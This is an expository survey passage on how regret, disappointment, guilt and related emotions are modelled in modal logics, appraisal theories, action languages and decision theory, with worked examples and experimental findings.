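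*The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (Gilovich and Medvec, 1994) concludes that actions cause more pain in the short term but that people regret inactions more in the long run. In one of its studies, 32 people at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York, thought of their biggest regrets of action and inaction and said which they regretted more. *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023) analyses the answers of 2,600 visitors to a Chicago museum, who each considered either the last few days or their whole life.

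| Who was asked, and about what period | Regretted an action more | Regretted an inaction more |
|---|---|---|
| Ithaca, past week | 53% | 47% |
| Ithaca, whole life | 16% | 84% |
| Chicago, last few days | 58% | 42% |
| Chicago, whole life | 51% | 49% |

In Chicago, inactions weighed more heavily over a lifetime than over a few days but did not overtake actions. Richardson and Gilovich suggest this was because many visitors were young and had less of a past to look back on. According to FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, Yeung and Feldman (2022) replicated the pattern from three of the original studies, with weaker effects, but not from the one in Ithaca. The shift over time seems real, but the 84% is probably far too high as a general estimate.

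Two of Gilovich and Medvec's explanations concern what people believe. As time passes, people exaggerate how well things would have gone had they acted, and the worries that held them back seem less convincing. A designer could represent these changes by using a new model for each moment, with updated beliefs about the forgone outcome. But Lorini and Schwarzentruber's definition requires knowledge, and people rarely know how a career they never tried would have turned out. Those who don't know have no regret under the definition, like Sanaz when she sent no gift.

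Some of these long-term regrets may be closer to sadness. Kahneman argued that they are mostly wistful and not very troubling. He then worked with Gilovich and Medvec on three studies, reported in *Varieties of regret*. They found that regrets about actions mainly bring "hot" emotions such as anger, while regrets about inactions are more often wistful or despairing. An evaluative-state model may be good enough for wistful regret about something one didn't do, but it omits what a person angry with herself is angry about.

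In *What You See is What You Regret*, Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues found that a single choice in a game like roulette can also produce both kinds of regret. Players bet on one of 36 numbers. After a loss, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they regretted choosing their number and how much they regretted not choosing the winning one. Regret about not choosing the winner was about 16 points higher in an experiment with 52 people and about 11 points higher in one with 98. When the screen listed some numbers as "hot" and another of these won, players reported more regret of both kinds, by about 4 points in the larger experiment. Their regret was weaker when the list was longer.

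Under Lorini and Schwarzentruber's formula, the player regrets losing but not her bet, as in rock-paper-scissors. The ratings fit a comparison with the number she now knows would have won. The logic can express this comparison only with a separate clause for each of the 36 numbers. Even then, the list of hot numbers would not affect the formula's result, since it changes neither what the player could have done nor what she wanted.

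## Logics of appraisal: joy, fear, guilt and other emotions

The roulette player who regrets missing the winning number may also be ashamed of having gambled and afraid to tell her husband. Most logics that cover several emotions build on the theory that Ortony, Clore and Collins published in 1988 in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*. They hoped artificial intelligence systems could use it to reason about emotion, and computer scientists, who call it the OCC theory, adopted it. Adam, Herzig and Longin (2009), in *A logical formalization of the OCC theory of emotions*, describe it as the most popular psychological model of emotion in computer science, but far less popular in psychology.

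### Events, actions and objects

In the OCC theory, an emotion is a positive or negative reaction to something, and its type depends on what the person is paying attention to. People judge events as desirable or undesirable by their own goals, the actions of agents as praiseworthy or blameworthy by their own standards, and objects as appealing or unappealing by their own tastes. For example, both teams' supporters react to the result of a World Cup final, but only the winning team's supporters find it desirable. The 1988 version of the theory has 22 types of emotion.

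| What the person reacts to | Types of emotion |
|---|---|
| An event that affects oneself | joy, distress |
| The prospect of an event | hope, fear |
| An expected event that did or did not happen | satisfaction, fears-confirmed, relief, disappointment |
| An event that affects someone else | happy-for, pity, resentment, gloating |
| An action | pride, shame, admiration, reproach |
| An action and its consequences | gratification, remorse, gratitude, anger |
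| An object | love, hate |

One situation can cause several of these emotions at once. Adam and colleagues describe two friends who apply for the same job. One gets it after exaggerating on his CV, and the other may be disappointed, happy for his friend and reproachful.

Regret is not one of the 22 types. Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer (2011), in *A formal model of emotion triggers*, suggest dividing distress by the kind of event that causes it, so that distress about losing a loved one would be grief and distress about losing an opportunity would be regret. The book's second edition (2022) discusses such "loss emotions" in the same chapter as joy and distress. Its index lists counterfactual emotions but not regret.

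If regret is a kind of distress, a person can feel it without having made a choice. A man who misses a job interview because the railway cancelled his train regrets the lost opportunity in this sense, although he could not have prevented the loss. This is close to Richardson's wide notion of regret, and an evaluative-state model could represent it if the model marked which events are lost opportunities.

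Remorse does require an action. It combines shame about one's own action with distress about a related consequence, and shame requires that the action violated a standard. According to Ortony and colleagues, standards are often moral but need not be, so someone who carelessly plays rock against a brother who always opens with paper could blame herself for playing badly. The second edition replaces remorse with "self-anger", which suits this player better. But the woman who guessed the wrong box did nothing blameworthy by any ordinary standard. In the OCC theory, her feeling about the empty box is distress, whether she picked it or the host handed it to her.

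### Formulas for twenty emotions

Adam and colleagues translated 20 of the 22 types into logic. They left out love and hate, which would need a logic that can refer to objects and their properties. For a given agent, their formulas use these operators:

- **Bel** *p*: the agent is certain that *p* is true, but may be wrong.
- **Prob** *p*: the agent thinks *p* more probable than not-*p*.
- **Des** *p*: *p* is desirable for the agent.
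- **Idl** *p*: the agent believes that *p* ought to be true, according to laws, morals or customs that the agent accepts.
- **Past** *p*: *p* is true now or was true at some earlier time.
- **After**(α, *p*): *p* will be true after the agent does action α.
- **Happens**(α, *p*): the agent is about to do α, and *p* will then be true.
- **Done**(α, *p*): the agent has just done α, and *p* was true before that.

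They also define Expect *p* as Prob *p* ∧ ¬Bel *p*, which means the agent thinks *p* is probable but not certain. The main emotions then have the following formulas.

| Emotion | Formula | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Joy about *p* | Bel *p* ∧ Des *p* | belief, desire |
| Distress about *p* | Bel *p* ∧ Des ¬*p* | belief, desire |
| Hope for *p* | Expect *p* ∧ Des *p* | expectation, desire |
| Fear of *p* | Expect *p* ∧ Des ¬*p* | expectation, desire |
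| Relief about *p* | Joy about *p* ∧ Bel Past Expect ¬*p* | belief, desire, past expectation |
| Disappointment about *p* | Distress about *p* ∧ Bel Past Expect ¬*p* | belief, desire, past expectation |
| Pride in doing α with result *p* | Bel *p* ∧ Bel Done(α, Idl Happens(α, *p*) ∧ Prob After(α, ¬*p*)) | belief, past expectation, standards, action |
| Shame at doing α with result *p* | Bel *p* ∧ Bel Done(α, Idl ¬Happens(α, *p*) ∧ Prob After(α, ¬*p*)) | belief, past expectation, standards, action |
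| Remorse at doing α with result *p* | Shame at doing α with result *p* ∧ Distress about *p* | all five |

Joy and distress are close to Azimipour and Naumov's happiness and sadness in a model with good worlds, because *p* is desirable if it is true in every world that fits the agent's desires. But the formulas for joy and distress use belief instead of knowledge, so a man who wrongly believes he has won a prize feels joy about it. They also lack the non-triviality condition, so under them every agent feels joy that 2 + 2 = 4.

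Adam and colleagues acknowledge another problem with desirability. If a man finds it desirable to marry Ann and desirable to marry Beth, their logic implies that he finds it desirable to marry both. They accept this to keep the logic simple.

In the logic of Adam and colleagues, hope and fear depend on which outcome the agent thinks more probable. They prove that nobody can hope for *p* and fear not-*p* at the same time. Someone waiting for a medical result therefore cannot both hope that she is healthy and fear that she is ill, though most people in her position would say they feel both. A person who buys a lottery ticket cannot hope to win, because she thinks she will probably lose. If she loses, her fear has come true, and she is not disappointed.

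Lorini and Schwarzentruber's definition of disappointment requires that other agents could have prevented the outcome, while the formula of Adam and colleagues requires that the agent once expected something better. The lottery player is disappointed on the first definition, since the draw could have gone her way. Conversely, someone who expected to win $100 on a bet, and then took a certain $10 after learning that the bet was off, is disappointed in the sense of Adam and colleagues even if nobody could have reinstated the bet. The OCC theory may be less strict than their formula, since the index of the second edition has an entry for disappointment in the absence of prior hope.

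Pride and shame both require the result to have been improbable. Adam and colleagues include this condition because people often obey the law without feeling proud. In their example, a woman who jumps into the water and saves a drowning child is proud because saving the child was ideal and she had little chance of success. She would not be proud if she thought it had been easy.

The condition works badly for shame. One example of remorse is a spy who has betrayed his country and caused damage. Under the formula, he feels remorse only if he thought beforehand that this would probably not happen. A spy who intended the betrayal and expected the damage would therefore feel neither shame nor remorse about the damage, however much he later regretted it. A designer would do better to require improbability for pride but not for shame.

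The formulas also cover feelings about other people. Someone is happy for a friend about *p* if she believes *p*, believes *p* is desirable for the friend, and finds it desirable that the friend believe *p*. She need not think the friend will ever find out. In Azimipour and Naumov's example, by contrast, Sanaz can be happy that Pavel is happy only if he knows about his gift. Adam and colleagues propose a stricter version, which also requires the person to think the friend will probably learn of *p*. They prove that anyone who is happy for a friend in this sense thinks the friend will probably feel joy.

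### What "action" means in these formulas

In the logic of Adam and colleagues, an action is something the agent does on purpose. An involuntary act such as a sneeze counts as an event, so an agent cannot be ashamed of it. Each action takes one time step, and all agents notice it. The formulas for pride, shame and remorse all contain the statement that the agent has done some action α, but none compares α with another action.

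The logic cannot express such a comparison, because each world has only one future. All the actions that agents perform at a given moment lead to the same next world. After(α, *p*) means that *p* is true in every world that α leads to. If nobody performs α, it leads to no world, so After(α, *p*) is true for every *p*.

Suppose the woman takes the left box and finds it empty. The statement "after she takes the right box, she has the prize" was true before she chose, but it does not describe her regret, because "after she takes the right box, she does not have the prize" was also true. Both were true because she did not take the right box. Happens does not help either, because "she is about to take the right box and will then have the prize" was false and would have been false wherever the prize was.

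Adam and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions of pride, shame and the emotions built on them make sense only if the agent believes that *p* would probably be false had the agent not done α. The logic cannot express this belief, so they assume it. Suppose that a second spy had already sold the same secrets, and that the first spy learns this after the damage is done. The formula for remorse is still true of the first spy if he originally thought the damage improbable. The assumption excludes this case, but it is not part of the formula, so a program that checks only the formula would wrongly attribute remorse to him.

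The logic can still represent some comparisons using the agent's earlier beliefs. Although each world has one future, an agent who has not yet decided considers several worlds possible, with different actions in them. The player whose brother always opens with paper believes, before she plays, that she will win if she plays scissors. This belief is nontrivial as long as she thinks she might play scissors. The logic can express that she believed this and then played rock. The player who lost to a stranger had no such belief about any move, and when she sees his paper, she has played rock in every world she considers possible. The logic can therefore express that someone ignored a better option she knew about, but not that she discovered one too late.

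### Emotions that steer the agent

John-Jules Meyer wanted emotions to be useful to artificial agents. He wrote his 2004 model in KARO, a logic of action, belief and choice. Adam and colleagues report that it has rules for joy, sadness, anger and fear, which depend on how the agent's plans are going. Meyer's notion of happiness depends on achieving subgoals. The model cannot represent pride or shame because it has no operator for social standards. Mehdi Dastani and Meyer later specified how the four emotions change an agent's plans, using the idea of an action tendency, the urge to act in a certain way that comes with an emotion. Adam and colleagues, by contrast, describe only what causes an emotion.

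Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer (2007), in *A Logic of Emotions for Intelligent Agents*, treat emotions as heuristics that narrow what an agent considers when making a decision. For example, a designer could make an agent reconsider its plan only when it fears that the plan will fail, so that it doesn't have to weigh every alternative at every step.

Their 2011 model returns to the causes of emotions and covers the whole OCC theory. It arranges the emotion types in a hierarchy, in which each type adds a condition to the one above it. An agent is displeased if it perceives a consequence of an event and finds it undesirable. This displeasure is distress if the consequence is actual and fear if it is only a prospect. Disappointment is distress because a desirable prospect did not come true. Being happy for someone is a kind of joy, since the other person's good fortune must also be desirable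 to the agent.

Steunebrink and colleagues keep desirability and undesirability separate, so one consequence can be both. Adam and colleagues do not allow this, so they split a friend's death after a painful illness into two consequences, the loss of the friend and the end of the suffering, and attach an emotion to each. Steunebrink and colleagues' approach spares the designer this division, but an agent can then feel joy and distress about the same consequence.

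The 2011 model also separates the moment that triggers an emotion from the experience that follows. An agent experiences an emotion if something triggered it in the past and its intensity is still above zero. In the logic of Adam and colleagues, by contrast, joy lasts as long as its conditions hold, which could be forever. *A Probabilistic Formalization of the OCC Event-Based Emotions* uses a probabilistic logic to represent the intensity of emotions about events.

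Steunebrink and colleagues do not make responsibility a condition for triggering pride, shame or remorse. They follow the OCC theory, in which responsibility affects only how praiseworthy or blameworthy an action is, and therefore how strong the emotion is. Remorse is shame about an action together with distress about a related consequence, where "related" presumably means that the action caused the consequence. A designer has to specify when an action counts as causing a consequence.

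Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning*, replace desirability with numbers, in a logic that can refer to objects and times. They calculate an event's value by adding the utilities of the facts it brings about, up to a chosen time, and subtracting those of the facts it ends. An agent feels joy if it believes that the event has a positive value for it and no bad consequences. Each formula includes a condition for how readily the agent reacts, because not everyone responds to the same event alike.

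This appraisal compares an event with the situation before it, not with what another choice would have brought. A woman who takes $10 instead of betting on a coin toss gains $10, so she feels joy whether the coin shows that the bet would have won $100 or nothing. An agent that relied on such values to improve its decisions would learn that taking the $10 went well, but not whether betting would have gone better.

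### Whether dynamic logic can express "could have prevented"

These models use dynamic logic, a family of logics with operators for what is true after an action. Lorini and Schwarzentruber object that dynamic logic cannot express that an agent could have prevented something. The objection clearly applies to the logic of Adam and colleagues, who agree that dynamic logic does not connect actions with their consequences in the way that responsibility requires, and who suggest moving to STIT ("seeing to it that") logic.

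But part of the difficulty comes from their assumption that each world has only one future, which they say rules out statements such as "if I had done α, then *p* would be true". Standard dynamic logic does not need this assumption, because it allows several actions to be possible at the same moment, each leading to its own worlds. If the host has already hidden the prize when the woman picks a box, such a logic can express that she has just taken the left box and that, at the moment before, taking the right box would have led to the prize. With a belief operator, it can also express that she now believes this.

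The objection is stronger when people act at the same time. In rock-paper-scissors, "after she plays scissors, she wins" is not true before the hands are visible, since the other player might play rock. To hold his actual move fixed, the designer has to name each pair of moves as a single action, such as "rock against paper". The statement that she could have prevented her loss then becomes a list with a clause for each pair. Two players have nine pairs of moves, which is manageable, but ten players have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. STIT needs only one operator, because "everyone but her" refers to the others' choices without naming them.

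A definition that names the actions, however, can use a clause such as "scissors would have won" to identify the better move. Lorini and Schwarzentruber's definition does not require the agent to know which move would have been better. Dynamic logic with several possible futures may therefore be more useful for an agent with few options. STIT gives a much shorter definition for a large group, but reasoning in the full logic is undecidable.

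### Guilt, pride and collective guilt

Emiliano Lorini, Dominique Longin and Eunate Mayor (2014) combine standards with STIT in *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution*. In their account, guilt and pride arise when people hold themselves responsible for a consequence, and moral approval and disapproval arise when they hold someone else responsible. These correspond respectively to shame, pride, admiration and reproach in the OCC theory. Since STIT describes what an agent's choice guarantees, the logic includes the link between an act and its result, which Adam and colleagues had to assume.

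The analysis distinguishes what an agent knows at three stages: before choosing, after choosing but before learning what the others chose, and after all the choices are public. These distinctions separate cases that Lorini and Schwarzentruber's 2009 logic treats alike. For example, a lorry driver who hits a child learns only at the third stage that taking the bypass would have prevented the accident. If he had known at the first stage that a child would run into the high street, people would blame him far more.

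It also covers collective responsibility and collective guilt, with operators for common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Collective guilt is relevant to the committee that voted 3–0 to close a library, because no member could have kept it open alone. A designer could define the members as sharing guilt if closing the library violated a standard they all accept and it is common knowledge among them that together they could have kept it open. Under this definition, the group can be guilty even though no member has anything to regret.

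Lorini (2017), in *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents*, gives guilt a number. His definition applies to games, in which each player chooses a strategy and the combination of strategies determines everyone's payoff. Each outcome *s* also has a degree of ideality, *I*(*s*), which measures how well it satisfies a norm. Each player *i* has a sensitivity to the norm, κᵢ, which is zero or more. The guilt of player *i* is

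Guiltᵢ(*s*) = κᵢ × (max *I*(*s*′ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) − *I*(*s*))

where *s*₋ᵢ stands for what the others actually did and the maximum covers every strategy *s*′ᵢ that player *i* could have chosen. The expression in brackets is the player's responsibility. It is the gap between the most ideal outcome that the player could have reached, given the others' choices, and the actual one. The definition makes the same comparison as "could have prevented", but adds a standard and a quantity.

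Lorini applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Lorini uses a fairness norm in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, which sets the ideality of an outcome equal to the payoff of the worse-off player. The table gives the payoffs after subtracting guilt, with the row player's payoff first and a guilt sensitivity of 1 for both players.

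| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 but feels guilt of 3, because cooperating would have raised the lower of the two payoffs from 0 to 3. Defecting is now worth 2 and cooperating 3, so cooperation is the best reply to cooperation. With these payoffs, this holds whenever sensitivity to guilt is above two thirds. Defection is still the best reply to defection. A player who defects against a cooperator feels guilt but no regret, because no other choice would have given that player more than 5.

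The definition is less convincing when a player cooperates and gets exploited. This player feels guilt of 1, because defecting would have raised the lower payoff from 0 to 1, but few people would feel guilty about having been cheated. The result follows because the norm depends only on the lower payoff, even when it belongs to the player who feels the guilt. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans's participants felt guiltier about harm to their mother than about harm to themselves, which suggests that a model of guilt should count harm to others separately.

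The formula does not represent what the agent knew, so it treats the blameless lorry driver like one who knew that the child would run out. It also assigns no guilt after the 3–0 vote, because no single member could have made the outcome more ideal. After a 2–1 vote, it would assign guilt to both members of the majority.

Lorini and Roland Mühlenbernd used such games to study how morality could evolve. They simulated populations whose members differed in their sensitivity to the fairness norm and played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, adapting to what others had done. More sensitive agents earned more in the long run, and when success determined which agents spread through the population, evolution favoured relatively high sensitivity. In these simulations, guilt leads agents to outcomes that benefit them, as Meyer intended emotions to do.

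### Checking how emotions change

All of the models so far determine which emotion a person has in a given situation. A program that talks to people also needs to predict how its own actions will change their emotions, a problem Brännström and Nieves (2026) address in *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming*. One of their motivating cases is a man who went to prison for trying to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had discussed his plans at length with a chatbot, whose replies seemed to support them.

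Brännström and Nieves describe an emotion as a combination of values, following Ira Roseman's appraisal theory instead of the OCC theory. The variables include whether the situation fits the person's needs, whether it fits their goals, who is accountable for it, and how much control the person has. An action can change these values and so move the person from one emotional state to another. They argue that modal logics often reduce an emotion to a single sentence such as "she is sad", and do not describe the rules by which one state leads to the next.

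In the action language C-MT, a designer specifies how each action changes the variables. A new kind of rule, "forbids to cause", excludes changes that the designer does not want. A program then translates the rules into answer set programming, in which a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy the stated rules and constraints. Each solution is a trajectory, a sequence of actions and the states they lead to.

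A tutoring program that has to tell a student she failed a test could give only the mark, or first show her that most of her mistakes were easy to correct. The designer might specify that the mark alone lowers her sense of control and that the explanation preserves it. If a rule forbids any message from taking her from high to low control, the solver returns only the trajectories that begin with the explanation. Because the rule applies at every step, the designer can check that a whole conversation respects it.

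Brännström and Nieves use this method to compare two theories of how people regulate their emotions. In the hedonic theory, people try to increase positive emotions and reduce negative ones. In the utilitarian theory, they care about what an emotion helps them do. Utilitarian rules might therefore let the tutor make the student slightly worried if that got her to revise, while hedonic rules would forbid it.

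The check is only as reliable as the designer's rules. If the student finds the explanation patronising and loses confidence, the program will have approved a message with the effect the rules were supposed to prevent. However, Brännström and Nieves allow an action to have several possible effects, so a cautious designer can include this reaction and look for a sequence of messages that works in either case.

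In this approach, actions mainly cause emotions, whereas in Lorini and Schwarzentruber's they are part of what an emotion is about. The two versions of the box story can still lead to different states, because the woman is accountable for the empty box if she picked it and the host is accountable if he handed it to her. But the designer has to choose the rule for assigning accountability. If people are accountable for whatever they voted for, all three members of the committee that voted 3–0 are accountable for the closure. If they are accountable only for what they could have prevented alone, none of them is.

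## Regret as a payoff difference in decision theory

Decision theorists defined regret as a difference in payoffs long before Lorini defined guilt as a difference in ideality. They describe a choice by a table with a row for each act and a column for each state of the world. A state specifies everything the agent does not control, such as how a coin lands or what other people do, so an act and a state together determine a payoff.

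The regret of an act in a state is the highest payoff available in that state minus the act's own payoff. The table below applies this to the woman who can take $10 or bet on a coin that pays $100 for heads.

| | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Regret if heads | Regret if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Take the $10** | 10 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| **Bet** | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Regret is positive exactly when another choice would have given a higher payoff with everything else held fixed. The definition therefore goes beyond the logicians' condition that the agent "could have prevented" the outcome, because it also measures how much better the other choice would have been. Payoffs also rank the outcomes, which is needed to handle the case of the parent at the hospital.

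### Regret before and after the choice

Once the coin has landed, only the column for that outcome matters. If the woman took the $10 and sees heads, her regret is 90, and this number can describe a feeling. If she does not learn how the coin landed, her regret depends on what she later believes about the bet.

Before the toss, the decision maker does not know which column of the payoff table applies, so each act has a list of possible regrets. She needs a rule for comparing these lists, and a program can follow such a rule without feeling anything.

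Leonard Savage and Jürg Niehans independently proposed the best-known rule, minimax regret, around 1950. Under this rule, the agent chooses the act whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret is 10 for the bet and 90 for the $10, so the agent takes the bet. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, describe the aim as limiting the "I wish I had chosen" feeling that an agent would have on learning the true state.

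The rule limits the size of the regret but not its likelihood. With a fair coin, the woman who bets has a regret of 10 half the time. The rule also ignores probabilities, so it recommends the bet even if the chance of heads is one in a thousand. It therefore suits an agent that has no idea how likely the states are, but it wastes information if the agent has some idea.

### An option that nobody takes

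Suppose an agent can choose between act a, which pays 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, and act b, which pays 4 in the first and 5 in the second. A third act, c, which pays 0 in the first and 12 in the second, may or may not be available.

| | Payoffs | Regrets without c | Largest | Regrets with c | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10, 0 | 0, 5 | **5** | 0, 12 | 12 |
| **b** | 4, 5 | 6, 0 | 6 | 6, 7 | **7** |
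| **c** | 0, 12 | | | 10, 0 | 10 |

Adding c changes the minimax regret choice from a to b, although the payoffs of a and b stay the same and the agent does not take c. A rule based only on each act's worst payoff would select b with or without c.

Many theorists consider this a defect, because an option that the agent rejects should not reverse its ranking of the others. The reply is that adding c increases how much the agent can miss out on. In the second state, someone who took a could have had 5 without c and 12 with it. This reply is convincing as a description of feelings but weaker as advice, because adding c does not make a itself any worse. An assistant that uses the rule to predict a person's choice has to know every option the person considered, and it may change the prediction by mentioning another.

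Halpern and Pass apply the rule to games by treating the other player's possible moves as the states. In the Traveler's Dilemma, an airline has damaged two identical suitcases and asks each owner to name a sum from $2 to $100. If the sums are equal, both owners get that sum. If not, the owner who named the lower sum gets it plus $2, and the other gets the lower sum minus $2. Naming $99 is slightly better than naming $100. Once $100 is ruled out, $98 is slightly better than $99, and repeating this reasoning leads to the standard game-theoretic solution, in which both owners ask for $2.

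Asking for $2 can lead to a regret of 97. Against someone who asks for $100, it pays $4, while asking for $99 would have paid $101. Asking for any sum from $96 to $100 leads to a regret of at most 3. If each owner now expects the other to stay in this range and calculates regret again, asking for $97 minimizes the largest regret, which is 2.

When Becker, Carter and Naeve invited members of the Game Theory Society to submit strategies for this game, 45 of them named a single sum. Of these, 33 named $95 or more and only 3 named $2. Against all the submitted strategies, $97 earned the most, averaging $85.09, while $2 averaged $3.92. Anyone who expected high requests would also have made one, so the result does not show that the theorists were minimising regret. But Halpern and Pass also predict lower requests when the reward and penalty are larger than $2, and other experimenters found this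 pattern.

In a game with several moves, minimizing the largest possible regret can lead a player to change her preference partway through, because some options are no longer available. *Iterated Regret Minimization in Game Graphs* (Filiot, Le Gall and Raskin, 2018) gives an example in which a player trying to keep her costs low can leave early, at a cost of 0 or 3 depending on her opponent. If she continues, she can choose a certain cost of 3 or a gamble that costs 0 or 4. When she plans in advance, the gamble has a largest regret of 4, because leaving early might have cost nothing, and the certain cost has a largest regret of 3, so she prefers the certain cost. Once she has continued and compares only the remaining options, the gamble's largest regret falls to 1, because the alternative would have cost 3 instead of 4. The certain cost still has a largest regret of 3, so she now prefers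 the gamble. A designer has to decide whether regret should include options the agent has already passed up.

### Regret theory

In 1982 the decision analyst David Bell and, separately, Loomes and Sugden (1982), in *Regret theory*, proposed that people anticipate regret and accept a lower payoff to avoid it. Unlike minimax regret, their theory uses the probabilities of the states. It compares two acts at a time. If state *j* has probability *pⱼ*, and act A pays *aⱼ* there while act B pays *bⱼ*, a person prefers A to B when

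*p*₁Q(u(*a*₁) − u(*b*₁)) + … + *pₙ*Q(u(*aₙ*) − u(*bₙ*)) > 0

Here u is what Loomes and Sugden call "choiceless" utility, the value an outcome would have for a person who received it without choosing it. The function Q turns a difference in utility into a weight. It gives equal and opposite weights to regret and rejoicing, so Q(−*d*) = −Q(*d*), and it is convex for positive differences, so large differences weigh more than proportionally. If the weights were exactly proportional, the theory would reduce to expected utility, the standard theory in which a person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability.

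Some economists instead write the utility of getting *x* and missing *y* as u(*x*) + R(u(*x*) − u(*y*)), where R adds utility for rejoicing and subtracts it for regret. The two versions are equivalent because, if *d* = u(*x*) − u(*y*) is the difference in basic utility, the total advantage of *x* over *y* is *d* + R(*d*) − R(−*d*), which equals Q(*d*).

The convexity of Q lets the theory explain why the same person buys lottery tickets and insurance. Take a $1 ticket with one chance in a thousand of winning $900, and a $1 policy against one chance in a thousand of losing $900. Each costs 10 cents more than it pays out on average. Buying either one leaves the person $899 better off in the rare state and $1 worse off otherwise. If utility equals money and Q squares the difference, the rare state adds about 808 to the sum and the common state subtracts about 1, so the person buys both.

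### Three equal lotteries in a cycle

Suppose that three states are equally likely and that utility equals money.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **B** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **C** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Compared with B, act A is 1 worse in state 1, 1 worse in state 2 and 2 better in state 3. If Q squares each difference and keeps its sign, the probability-weighted sum is (4 − 1 − 1)/3 = 2/3, so the person prefers A. Any convex Q gives the same preference, because one difference of 2 outweighs two differences of 1. B has the same advantage over C, and C has it over A. The person therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

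This cycle violates transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It is odder still because A, B and C are the same lottery, which pays 1, 2 or 3 with equal chances. They differ only in which rolls of the die give which payoff. If a separate die determined the payoff of each act, any difference in A's favour would be as likely as the same difference in B's favour, and the person would be indifferent. Minimax regret also produces the cycle. Between A and B, the largest regret is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the rule favours A, and it favours B over C and C over A in the same way.

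A trader could apparently exploit such a person, who would pay a little to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, extend the theory to more than two acts and argue that people with these preferences need not be exploited this way. The example suggests why, since each act leaves regrets of 0, 1 and 2 in some order when all three are offered together, and the person then has no reason to pay for a swap. The trader profits only if the person judges each offer without considering later ones.

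### Disappointment needs only one act

The logicians' disappointment depends on what others could have prevented, but the economists' compares an outcome with what the person expected from the act they chose. David Bell's *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1985) points out that $10,000 may bring more happiness as the top prize in a lottery than as the lowest. If a lottery pays $10,000 or nothing with equal chances, the expectation is $5,000, so a person who wins $10,000 is elated. If it pays $10,000 or $20,000 with equal chances, the expectation is $15,000, so $10,000 is disappointing.

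In the theory of Loomes and Sugden (1986), in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, this feeling adds to or subtracts from the basic utility of the outcome. One can write the value of an act as

*p*₁[u(*a*₁) + D(u(*a*₁) − *m*)] + … + *pₙ*[u(*aₙ*) + D(u(*aₙ*) − *m*)]

where *m* is the act's expected utility. D is positive for outcomes above the expectation and negative for those below it. A, B and C all have an expectation of 2, and each gives a disappointment of 1, an elation of 1 and a neutral result with equal chances. The theory therefore ranks them equal. Since it gives every act a single number, it can never produce a cycle.

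In *Disappointment without prior expectation*, Delquié and Cillo (2006) drop the assumption that people form a definite expectation. In their model, someone who gets 2 from lottery A may compare it with the 3 and the 1 that the same lottery could have paid. In *Disappointment Models*, Chauveau and Nalpas (2010) develop a theory from choices alone that includes Loomes and Sugden's as a special case. All of these versions need only the probabilities of the chosen act's outcomes.

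Regret theory's predictions also depend on which outcomes of the two gambles occur together. Zeelenberg and colleagues' two gambles have the same four payoffs in a different order. Disappointment theory therefore ranks them equally, while regret theory predicts that a person will prefer the one that pays $100 when the other pays nothing. An assistant that knows only each gamble's payoffs and their odds can predict disappointment but not regret.

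### Do people choose in cycles?

Most of the early evidence came from experiments designed to test expected utility. *Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice under Uncertainty* (Loomes and Sugden, 1987) instead reports an experiment designed to measure the effects of regret and disappointment and their relative importance. Preference cycles offer a sharper test between the two theories, because regret theory allows them and disappointment theory does not.

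Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, asked 200 people to make 20 choices, each between two gambles. Every participant held a sealed envelope containing a ticket with a number from 1 to 100, and at the end a die roll determined which choice they would play for real money. Fifteen of the choices came from sets of three gambles.

| | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
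|---|---|---|---|
| **Long shot** | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| **Safer bet** | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| **Sure thing** | £4 | £4 | £4 |

Regret theory allows a cycle in only one direction, in which people choose the safer bet over the long shot, the sure thing over the safer bet, and the long shot over the sure thing. Convexity gives extra weight to the widest gap in each column. The widest gap in the first column, between £18 and £4, favours the long shot over the sure thing. The widest gap in the second, between £8 and £0, favours the safer bet over the long shot. People who were only making mistakes would cycle equally often in both directions.

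Between 14% and 29% of participants cycled on each set. Over the whole experiment, 98 people cycled only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the opposite direction and 11 in both, while 72 never cycled. The predicted direction was more common in all ten sets, and the difference was statistically significant in seven.

The results also bear on the older puzzle of why people often choose a safer bet over a long shot but ask a higher price for the long shot when selling it. A person whose preferences form the predicted cycle would do this, because she values the long shot at more than £4 and the safer bet at less. Critics had blamed the procedures for eliciting prices, but the 1991 experiment did not ask for prices.

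The main rival explanation is event-splitting, the tendency to give an event more weight when a display divides it into two. In the choice between the long shot and the safer bet, the display showed £8 in two columns of 30 tickets each. If two columns attract more weight than a single column of 60, the safer bet gains an advantage unrelated to regret. That advantage would disappear in the choice against the sure thing, where one column for the £8 would be enough. Tests that rearrange how outcomes pair up face the same difficulty, because rearranging them often changes the number of columns too. Starmer and Sugden found in 1993 that event-splitting could explain a substantial part of the evidence for regret theory.

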